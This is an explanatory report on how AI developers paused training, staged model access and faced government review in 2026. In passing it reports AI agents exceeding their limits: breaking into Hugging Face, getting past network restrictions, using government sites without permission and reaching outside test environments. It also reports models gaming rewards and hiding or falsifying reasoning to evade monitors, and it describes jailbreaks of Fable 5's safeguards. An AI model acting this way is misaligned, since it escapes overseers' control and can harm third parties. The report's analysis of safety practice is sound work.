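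Delay can still help with the problems in testing methods if developers use the time for research on better tests, though a few weeks for one model is unlikely to be enough. METR thought the risk was low because current models have limited capabilities. If that is what keeps them safe, slower growth in capabilities gives researchers longer to improve their methods before that protection runs out. Delaying the release of a finished model does much less, since Anthropic considers internal use the more likely route to a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

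## What happened when developers slowed down on their own?

OpenAI paused part of its most advanced training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and in November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model. The delays lasted weeks, and existing products stayed available. OpenAI used the time to improve its monitoring and containment, but it's too early to judge what Anthropic will gain. There is no good evidence that any rival slowed down in response.

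| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in; signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | An agent that got past network restrictions; agents that used government websites without permission | No incident; a decision to require better security and alignment |
| What stopped | RL on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned RL run; much work with Astra | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
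| What continued | Smaller training runs, some Astra work, existing products | ChatGPT, the API and the launch of two cheaper models | Existing products |
| Length | Two weeks for RL, longer for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Cost | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | An abandoned training run, with no figure | No figure; more than 100 staff moved |
| Result by early December | Wider monitoring and stronger isolation | A new training run and tighter containment | Not yet known |

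### The August pause

OpenAI's first slowdown had two causes. In July its models broke into Hugging Face, where an agent accessed and modified a repository outside its test limits, according to CyberInsider. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", the technology site tbreak reported, citing the BBC. In early August OpenAI found that Astra, which had taken no part in the break-in, might have critical hacking abilities.

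Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the paused workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL, and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools.

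The Astra finding led to further restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it was pausing all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. These restrictions weren't entirely voluntary, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But OpenAI wrote that framework, and on 18 August it said it now needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

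On the same day, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in RL and described it in the past tense, but the largest planned RL run was still on hold. Meanwhile, OpenAI trained smaller models and tested how they behaved, to gather evidence about its safeguards before scaling up. This is more useful than just waiting, since a small run may reveal a problem while it is still easy to fix.

The incident on 20 September was an early test of what the pause had achieved. An agent again got past OpenAI's network restrictions, but the monitoring caught it quickly, so detection seems to have been working better than containment. OpenAI judged the incident less serious than the earlier one.

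Part of the monitoring relies on models' written reasoning. Research, including work by Anthropic's scientists, has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their reasoning.

### The September pause

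OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October. The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by its latest models, but not ChatGPT or the API, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). It was broader than the two-week RL pause but a few days shorter. OpenAI was able to launch GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days into the pause because both models were already trained.

News reports emphasised different causes for the pause. 北京商报 focused on the agent that got past the network restrictions. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* put agents' unexpected behaviour on government websites in its headline, and Beaumont also mentioned unauthorised access to those sites. The start date suggests the network incident was the immediate trigger, but OpenAI was dealing with both problems when it announced the pause on 25 September.

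OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which the incident happened. 北京商报 reported that the scoring in that run already penalised escapes of this kind, so the company planned a new run with more alignment training. Abandoning a run is stronger evidence that a developer gave something up than a pause alone, because a developer can resume a paused run where it left off but gets much less out of the computing power it used on an abandoned one.

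OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Setting a condition rather than a date is sensible, but the company didn't give outsiders a way to check whether the condition had been met. On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI also said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It left open the possibility of more pauses as its models improve.

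### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Amodei described three separate delays at Anthropic, and some news reports ran them together.

- *General release.* Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" and pushed back some launches, because its classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models.
- *Internal deployment.* It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
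- *Pretraining.* It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January.

The six weeks apply only to pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay is "at least six weeks" and is mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Weights are the trained parameters, and anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. The pause in general releases has no stated length and lasts until the classifiers improve.

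Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted the passages on release and internal deployment but applied the six-week delay to the public release. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also described a paused release, though the article said that Anthropic had pushed back training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, accurately led with the pause in general releases, but that was a separate decision from the six-week delay. Ortutay's Associated Press report, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, both reported the six-week delay correctly.

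The two kinds of delay address different dangers. Holding back a finished model keeps it away from criminals while Anthropic improves its classifiers, but the company still has the model and may use it for research. Postponing pretraining means the next model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can steal it or lose control of it, but this doesn't prevent the misuse of models already on sale. A reader who mistook the six-week pretraining delay for a release delay would expect a new Claude model in January, when Anthropic would only be starting to train one.

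### The staff transfers and the 14-day wait

In the months before the essay, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan. They came from the pretraining, RL and inference teams.

These transfers may slow Anthropic for longer than the postponement. Starting the pretraining run in January delays it by about six weeks, but if the researchers stay in their new jobs, the teams that build models will have fewer people for the next run too. The effect depends on the size of those teams and whether Anthropic hires replacements. Better use of AI agents could make up for some of the missing staff.

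Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is an experiment, meant as a first small step towards limiting recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggested that the industry as a whole wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one.

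A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work 10% faster. In 14 days they would do what used to take 15.4 days, so by waiting they lose 1.4 days of progress at the old pace. With a 90-day wait, they would lose nine days. If the new model instead doubled their speed, they would lose 14 days of progress at the old pace during a 14-day wait.

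The rule would therefore have little effect while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, but a larger one if self-improvement accelerated sharply. It also gives Anthropic two weeks to examine a new model before that model influences its successors. That could help with problems that show up quickly, but METR had about as long with Claude Mythos 5.1 (ten business days) and still had to rely mostly on information from Anthropic.

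### How customers and investors responded

Customers had little to respond to. OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its API running during both pauses. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Anthropic's delay did not affect the availability of its current models. Demand for Astra exceeded OpenAI's capacity in September, so the August slowdown evidently hadn't driven away many buyers.

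The slowdowns made some people wait longer for new models and features. Anthropic's pause in general releases held back models that customers might have wanted, and earlier in the year its product teams had stopped developing new features while they worked on security. Amodei called the delays to release and internal deployment "costly", but neither he nor OpenAI has published an estimate of lost sales.

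Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei's essay appeared. The timing doesn't establish that investors were rewarding caution.

Nolan also reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated or mistaken. Investors may have reacted to the rumours, the staff transfers, the wider market or the fact that current products were unaffected. Comparing similar companies' shares that morning would help a little, but it couldn't separate the effect of Anthropic's news from that of the rumours. The rise shows only that a developer can announce a delay without its shares falling that morning.

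There is no comparable figure for OpenAI's August pause, because the company was still preparing for a stock market listing at the time.

### Did any rival slow down?

Anthropic slowed some of its work in the summer, but probably not because of OpenAI. A few days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had said its safeguards were sound enough to carry on, so The Next Web described a public split between the two companies. On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading AI developers to reveal such a pause.

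Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes how Anthropic slowed down after the incidents it disclosed in July. The company stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier RL environments for several weeks. Anthropic said it needed the time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where its models worked. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. By the time of the disclosure, most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

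These pauses had a separate cause and probably began before OpenAI announced anything, so they aren't evidence that one company was copying the other. They also make Anthropic's August statement look incomplete. Anthropic could fairly argue that its incidents required a pause even though its models' growing capabilities did not, but for several weeks the public heard only the part about capabilities.

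At a company meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers, Siddiqui reported, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI paused alone later that month. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three days before OpenAI announced its pause, so the launch doesn't show that Anthropic ignored the pause.

By 1 December OpenAI had published another proposal, for thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone could lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal responds to the problem of pausing alone, but it is not a decision to match Anthropic's pause. However, Anthropic's announcement was less than a week old by then, and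 a rival that decided to postpone a training run might not say so for months.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that OpenAI had already slowed about as much as Anthropic because of its own safety problems. OpenAI's two pauses total roughly 25 days, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic, although the two companies paused different kinds of work. If RogerDearnaley is right, Anthropic was giving up less of its competitive position than a six-week pause would suggest, but the pause would still delay its next model.

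### Were the delays too short?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival is three months, six weeks is almost half of it.

A six-week delay looks smaller next to the pace of development. Anthropic's last two main model generations came out 383 days apart, so six weeks is about 11% of a generation. The best public score on Epoch's capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points every six weeks.

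Anthropic may also recover some of the time. Its spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If the computing power available for pretraining grows at the same rate, Anthropic will have about 17% more of it after six weeks. A run that would have taken 90 days in November would then take about 77, and the model would be ready 29 days late instead of 42. This example is simplified, since new chips arrive in batches and the company may use the extra capacity to train a larger model instead.

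Six weeks could be plenty of time to restrict who can reach the model's weights, but it seems short for improving alignment, especially if Anthropic first needs better tests to tell whether it has succeeded. Amodei said that Anthropic would postpone the run further if it wasn't satisfied in January.

### Who decides, and who can check?

Anthropic chose the delay, set its own standard and will decide whether it has met it. Critics have some reason to be wary of this. When the company dropped its earlier commitment to pausing in February, it argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, PC Gamer reported. In June it again argued against a pause by a single company, saying this would change who was in the lead without bringing about the broader deliberation that was needed, according to Quartz (2026).

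Six weeks is far shorter than the kind of pause Anthropic was arguing against, so the November decision doesn't contradict its earlier position. It does show that the company thinks it can delay somewhat without waiting for everyone else. RogerDearnaley explained why it might not go further. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well with Anthropic leading the race and a 60% chance with somebody else leading, then stopping alone would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. The numbers are only an illustration, and the argument has the obvious weakness that any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use it, and they can't all be right.

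The announcement also came amid strong criticism. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases it had less choice than it seemed. He also considers the standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". Amodei responds to the complaint about self-chosen limits by saying that the law should eventually set them.

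Such a delay is difficult to check from outside. Anthropic itself said in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public false claim. Afterimage thought that Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain by lying. Both points are reasons to doubt an outright lie, but neither rules out a delay that happened to fit the company's schedule.

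Embedded evaluators may be better able to check whether Anthropic had really planned to begin pretraining in November, and whether it begins in January only after the promised improvements. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have "employee-like access" at the company.

### Did a shortage of chips make pausing easier?

Siddiqui linked OpenAI's talk of slowing down to its shortage of computing power, which had just forced it to stop accepting new ChatGPT Pro subscribers. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing training if it can use the training chips to serve customers.

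This explanation doesn't fit the August pause well, because OpenAI disclosed that pause more than two weeks before it released Astra, and demand for Astra caused the shortage. It is more plausible for September, when the pause began ten days after the sign-ups stopped. But OpenAI also had a specific incident to deal with, and it gave up a training run it had already paid for, so pausing may have been both convenient and necessary.

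Similar doubts apply to Anthropic's six-week delay. If the chips set aside for pretraining went to safety research or to serving customers, the delay slowed the development of new capabilities. If Anthropic used them for more RL on its existing models, those models may have kept improving during the delay. Amodei's announcement covers only when pretraining starts, so it doesn't show which of these happened. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how they divide their computing power, and its own figures for November to January would largely answer the question.

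## How else could a developer release its models?

A developer can change how it releases models without slowing its research. It can give different users different levels of access, publish launch dates in advance, make each model a smaller advance on the last, or keep its strongest models for its own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI already vary access by user, which helps prevent criminal misuse but does little about a model that misbehaves on its own. No frontier developer appears to have adopted a fixed launch calendar.

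### One model under two names

Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic lets anyone on a paid plan use it. Mythos has looser safeguards for people whose work needs them, and those people have to apply for access.

In April 2026 Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyberdefenders and critical software providers, through Project Glasswing. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general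 release. It released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, less than three months after judging the model too disruptive for the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out.

When someone sends Fable a request, classifiers check whether it concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If it does, a weaker model answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said requests were redirected in fewer than 5% of sessions. For Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, Opus 4.8 still answers most cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers biology requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

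Classifiers that flag only 5% of sessions can still flag a lot of harmless work. If one session in 1,000 is malicious and the classifiers catch every malicious one, 49 of every 50 flagged sessions are harmless. Anthropic accepted such false positives in June so that it could release Fable sooner, and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus.

By September, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards were interrupting Claude Code users about 60% less often, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The drop came partly from better detection and partly from Anthropic's decision to let Fable look for software flaws, though not write attacks that use them.

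### Who qualifies for Mythos

Security workers apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
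| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | A track record, such as an accreditation or certified testers | Authority to test such systems, and a list of what Red Team Access blocks |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

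Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to work for clients, who may receive finished results but can't prompt the model themselves. Life scientists apply through another programme, which loosens the biology safeguards and leaves the others in place.

Anthropic has also put Mythos inside a narrower product. Since August, the company's Enterprise customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and suggest patches, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This gives defenders much of the model's benefit without giving each of them a general-purpose hacking tool.

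OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 7 August the company split access for approved defenders into a Blue tier for most defensive work and a Red tier.

### How staged access fails

The obvious danger is that someone gets past the safeguards on the public version. Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Within weeks, a technique that got past Fable 5's safeguards led the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so vetted defenders also lost access for a time. The models returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

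Blocking 99% of attempts offers less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, there would be a 63% chance that at least one in 100 would succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, and each failure gives Anthropic a chance to notice the account. The company says it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. To help catch them, it keeps Mythos-class traffic for 30 days by default, which some businesses dislike.

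Vetting sometimes wrongly grants or denies access. An employee of an approved firm could misuse the model, and a capable but little-known tester may lack the right certificates. Access can also depend on nationality. In September only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a hospital network elsewhere had to defend itself with something weaker.

Staged access also does little to address misalignment. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so Anthropic expects them to be about equally well aligned. A vetted user is unlikely to ask the model to attack a stranger's server, but the model might still attack one while carrying out a legitimate task.

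Some stages have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge for each use until it had enough computing capacity.

### A launch calendar and longer support

Other kinds of software often come out on fixed dates. A new version of the Ubuntu operating system comes out every April and October, and every two years one of these versions gets five years of standard support. The programming language Python gets a new version each October, which receives fixes for five years. A business can choose a version, test its products once and plan its next upgrade years ahead.

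AI models are harder to plan around because a replacement can behave differently without visibly breaking anything. Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* (2026) lists changes in speed, token use, refusals and the format of answers, none of which necessarily causes an error message. For example, a system that reads invoices could keep running while the new model occasionally left out a tax number. Businesses can also spend millions of dollars on a model that is outdated by the end of the quarter, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026).

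For cautious customers, though, retirement dates matter more than launch dates, because a launch doesn't force anyone to retest. A customer who adopted every new OpenAI model would retest about 11 times a year, based on the median gap between the company's releases in early 2026. One who stayed on GPT-5 could keep using it for 16 months, until it leaves the API on 11 December 2026.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for specialised versions, but a preview may get only two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Its *Model deprecations* also lists an earliest retirement date, usually a year after launch. Anthropic's five retirement announcements in 2026 each gave 60 to 62 days' notice.

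These promises aren't absolute. On 14 October OpenAI said it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API on 14 January, only three months later. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement. A developer objected on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

Longer notice doesn't help much if the replacement will soon be shut down too. In mid-2026 OpenAI was telling users of GPT-5 Nano, which was due to shut down in December, to move to GPT-5.4 Nano. On 1 October it announced that GPT-5.4 Nano would shut down in April 2027, and it now recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both. Customers who promptly followed the first advice have to move a second time, which they would have avoided by waiting.

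Ordinary users can also need time to switch models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back because some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative writing to another model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it gave 15 days' notice (OpenAI, 2026).

Five years of support would be expensive for an AI developer. Ubuntu's users run old versions on their own computers, but a hosted model occupies the developer's chips, and Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Many customers also wouldn't use the extra years. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel, which hosts web applications, have a half-life of six weeks. If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, about 5% is left after six months. But web developers probably switch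 faster than banks do, and that last 5% may include the customers who find retesting hardest. OpenAI sometimes lets customers arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and those customers then pay for the chips.

All of these commitments concern retirement. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits to launching models on set dates, and Ubuntu's approach doesn't transfer easily to AI models. Ubuntu's developers can leave out a feature that isn't ready by April and release the rest. An AI developer can't remove dishonesty from a finished model in the same way, so the whole model has to wait.

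A fixed release schedule could make rushed reviews more likely. If launches happened only once every three months, a model that needed one more week of testing would be delayed by 13 weeks, so managers would have a strong reason to approve it on time. A safer schedule would treat each date as the earliest possible launch and let a late model come out when it is ready. Outside testers could still reserve staff in advance, although customers would lose some certainty. Rivals would also know the date and could launch a competing model the week before.

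### Smaller steps

OpenAI has long argued for what it calls iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a series of gradually stronger models and learns from how people use each one. Smaller increases in capability should produce smaller surprises. If something goes wrong, the developer can fix its safeguards before it builds or releases a model that could do more damage.

The Fable releases offer some support for this. Customers complained about blocked requests, data retention and price, and Anthropic addressed all of them in Fable 5.1, 84 days after Fable 5. The June jailbreak led to a stronger classifier before a more capable model arrived. Mythos 5.1 was also much less likely than Mythos 5 to reach outside its test environment when given an impossible task. But Anthropic found this in its own tests, so it might have fixed the problem without releasing anything.

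Developers need time to learn from how people use a model, and some recent launches left very little. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, according to endoflife.date, a week after GPT-6 Sol. A developer can find common bugs in a week, but Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers.

Ability can also rise sharply between models with similar version numbers. On a test of how well agents do scientific research, scores roughly tripled within five months, from 24.7% for Fable 5 to 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. Anthropic ran the tests with safeguards switched on, so looser safeguards may explain a little of the rise.

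The main objection to smaller steps is that they can add up to the same pace, with more reviews. At the current rate, a year's progress is about 14 points on Epoch's capability index. A developer could cover that with one release and one five-week review, or with seven two-point releases and 35 weeks of reviews. It would be tempted to shorten the reviews by checking only what had changed since the previous model.

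Small declines can then build up unnoticed. If reviewers allow each new model to misbehave up to 5% more often than the one before, the seventh can misbehave 41% more often than the original (1.05⁷ ≈ 1.41) and still pass review. Comparing every model with a fixed standard would prevent this, and developers could still skip tests that a small change clearly doesn't affect.

To slow capability gains as well, a developer would have to limit the size of each step and set a minimum time between steps. A limit of two points every eight weeks would allow 13 points a year, hardly slower than now, while two points every twelve weeks would allow fewer than nine. However, steps this small are difficult to measure, as Google's Gemini 2.5 releases showed. And if the limit covered only released models, the developer could still advance much faster in private.

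### Keeping the strongest models internal

A developer could stop releasing its frontier models and use them only internally. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that this idea is under discussion and that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be made safe for the public. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

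Mills's sources said these models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Reinforcement learning had made them better at gaming their rewards, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading reasoning for the monitors. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common these views are at companies with thousands of staff. But the concern about hidden reasoning fits OpenAI's published finding that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

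OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed the internal-only option more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides.

Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, provided nobody steals it. The public can still benefit from the results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can study the proof without having the model. According to Mills, some people would also let outsiders use the model through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. Anthropic's code scanner, which uses Mythos, already works somewhat like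 this.

But the model can still harm the company that runs it, or escape its controls and harm others, as happened at Hugging Face. Anthropic thinks internal use is the more likely route to a catastrophe from misalignment. Inside the company, a model may have access to the code and security systems that are supposed to control its successors.

An internal-only policy would also widen the gap between developers and everyone else. At the frontier's current pace, a company that held back its models for six months would be about seven points ahead of the public on Epoch's index, roughly what Google gained with Gemini 3 Pro. The gap could grow faster if the unreleased model sped up research. Defenders would use older tools, and independent researchers couldn't look for faults in the models that worried staff most.

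The developer would lose sales too. It could use the strongest model to improve cheaper ones and sell those, but a rival offering direct access might take its best customers. This makes the policy hard for one company to sustain, especially one with Anthropic's computing bills.

### Howard's proposal

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, proposed something close to the reverse in June 2026, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The developer with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could use it for that. Howard argued that the frontier then wouldn't advance, "by definition", and that no company could gain a dangerous amount of power over the others.

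Howard accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for its own frontier research while saying it would sabotage others who tried. He would rather open recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible than slow it down. His proposal is for companies that have the best model and say they want a slowdown.

The frontier could still advance under this rule. Say developer A's best model scores 100 and developer B's scores 95. B can use A's model for research and might build one that scores 102. B then has to stop using its new model for frontier research, but it can keep using A's. When the top two are close, the leader would always be working with a model only slightly behind its best one, so the rule would slow it little. If one developer were far ahead, the rule would slow it much more and help the others catch up, so it would do more to prevent a runaway lead than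 to stop progress.

The proposal goes further than Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research, because the restriction lasts as long as the developer leads, and its rivals get access in the meantime. But giving everyone access conflicts with keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals. A public model with safeguards, such as Fable, could achieve both aims if the safeguards held and didn't block AI research.

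The rule would also have to cover unreleased models. Otherwise, a company could keep its strongest model private and continue using it while a rival's public model ranked first. Outsiders would need to know what each developer had built and how its staff were using it. They would also need to distinguish frontier research from ordinary programming, which the same people may do with the same model on the same day.

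## How has government review changed release dates?

In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launch, and OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 in a limited preview for 13 days at the US government's request. A voluntary review framework has existed since August, but the White House kept it confidential, so outsiders can't tell which later models went through it. The EU has stronger legal powers, but most of them apply only once a model is on sale.

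| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export controls | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Who decided | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, with the administration approving the first customers |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before general release |
| What testers examined | A way around Fable's safeguards, then a new classifier | Hacking ability and safeguards |
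| Who had access | Nobody for two weeks, then approved US organisations | About 20 companies at first |
| What ended it | A letter from the Commerce Secretary, after Anthropic added the classifier | General release, after more testing and changes |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |

### Why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

The US government helped test Fable 5 before its launch on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, US and British officials and private groups had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees.

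The directive came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. A laboratory can comply by checking who is in the room, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

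The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

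If those tests are right, the directive kept foreigners from something they could already get elsewhere. But nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to downplay the finding.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it, but only to US organisations it had approved, which GovConWire describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure.

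Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter telling Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Its new classifier also blocked more coding requests that were harmless, which CyberScoop expected to make the model even harder to use for defence.

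More testing before launch might have found Amazon's technique, but it wouldn't have settled whether the technique was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model, because Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for that. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

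### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI received no such directive. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 at the White House during the company's month of talks with officials. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that he told staff officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's own account sounds milder, saying that it had told the government about the preview partners' participation. Axios also reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies.

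OpenAI could legally have refused, but the government had restricted Anthropic's models only two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to think that refusing might have consequences.

OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding flaws than at attacking systems by itself. In Firefox and Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete, working attack. OpenAI therefore rated the model below its Critical threshold. The preview was also meant to show whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

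The government didn't publish what it tested or what it wanted OpenAI to fix. After the general release on 9 July, Altman said the company had made "many changes" and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", Axios reported. That suggests the review had some substance, but outsiders can't tell how much safer the model became in those 13 days.

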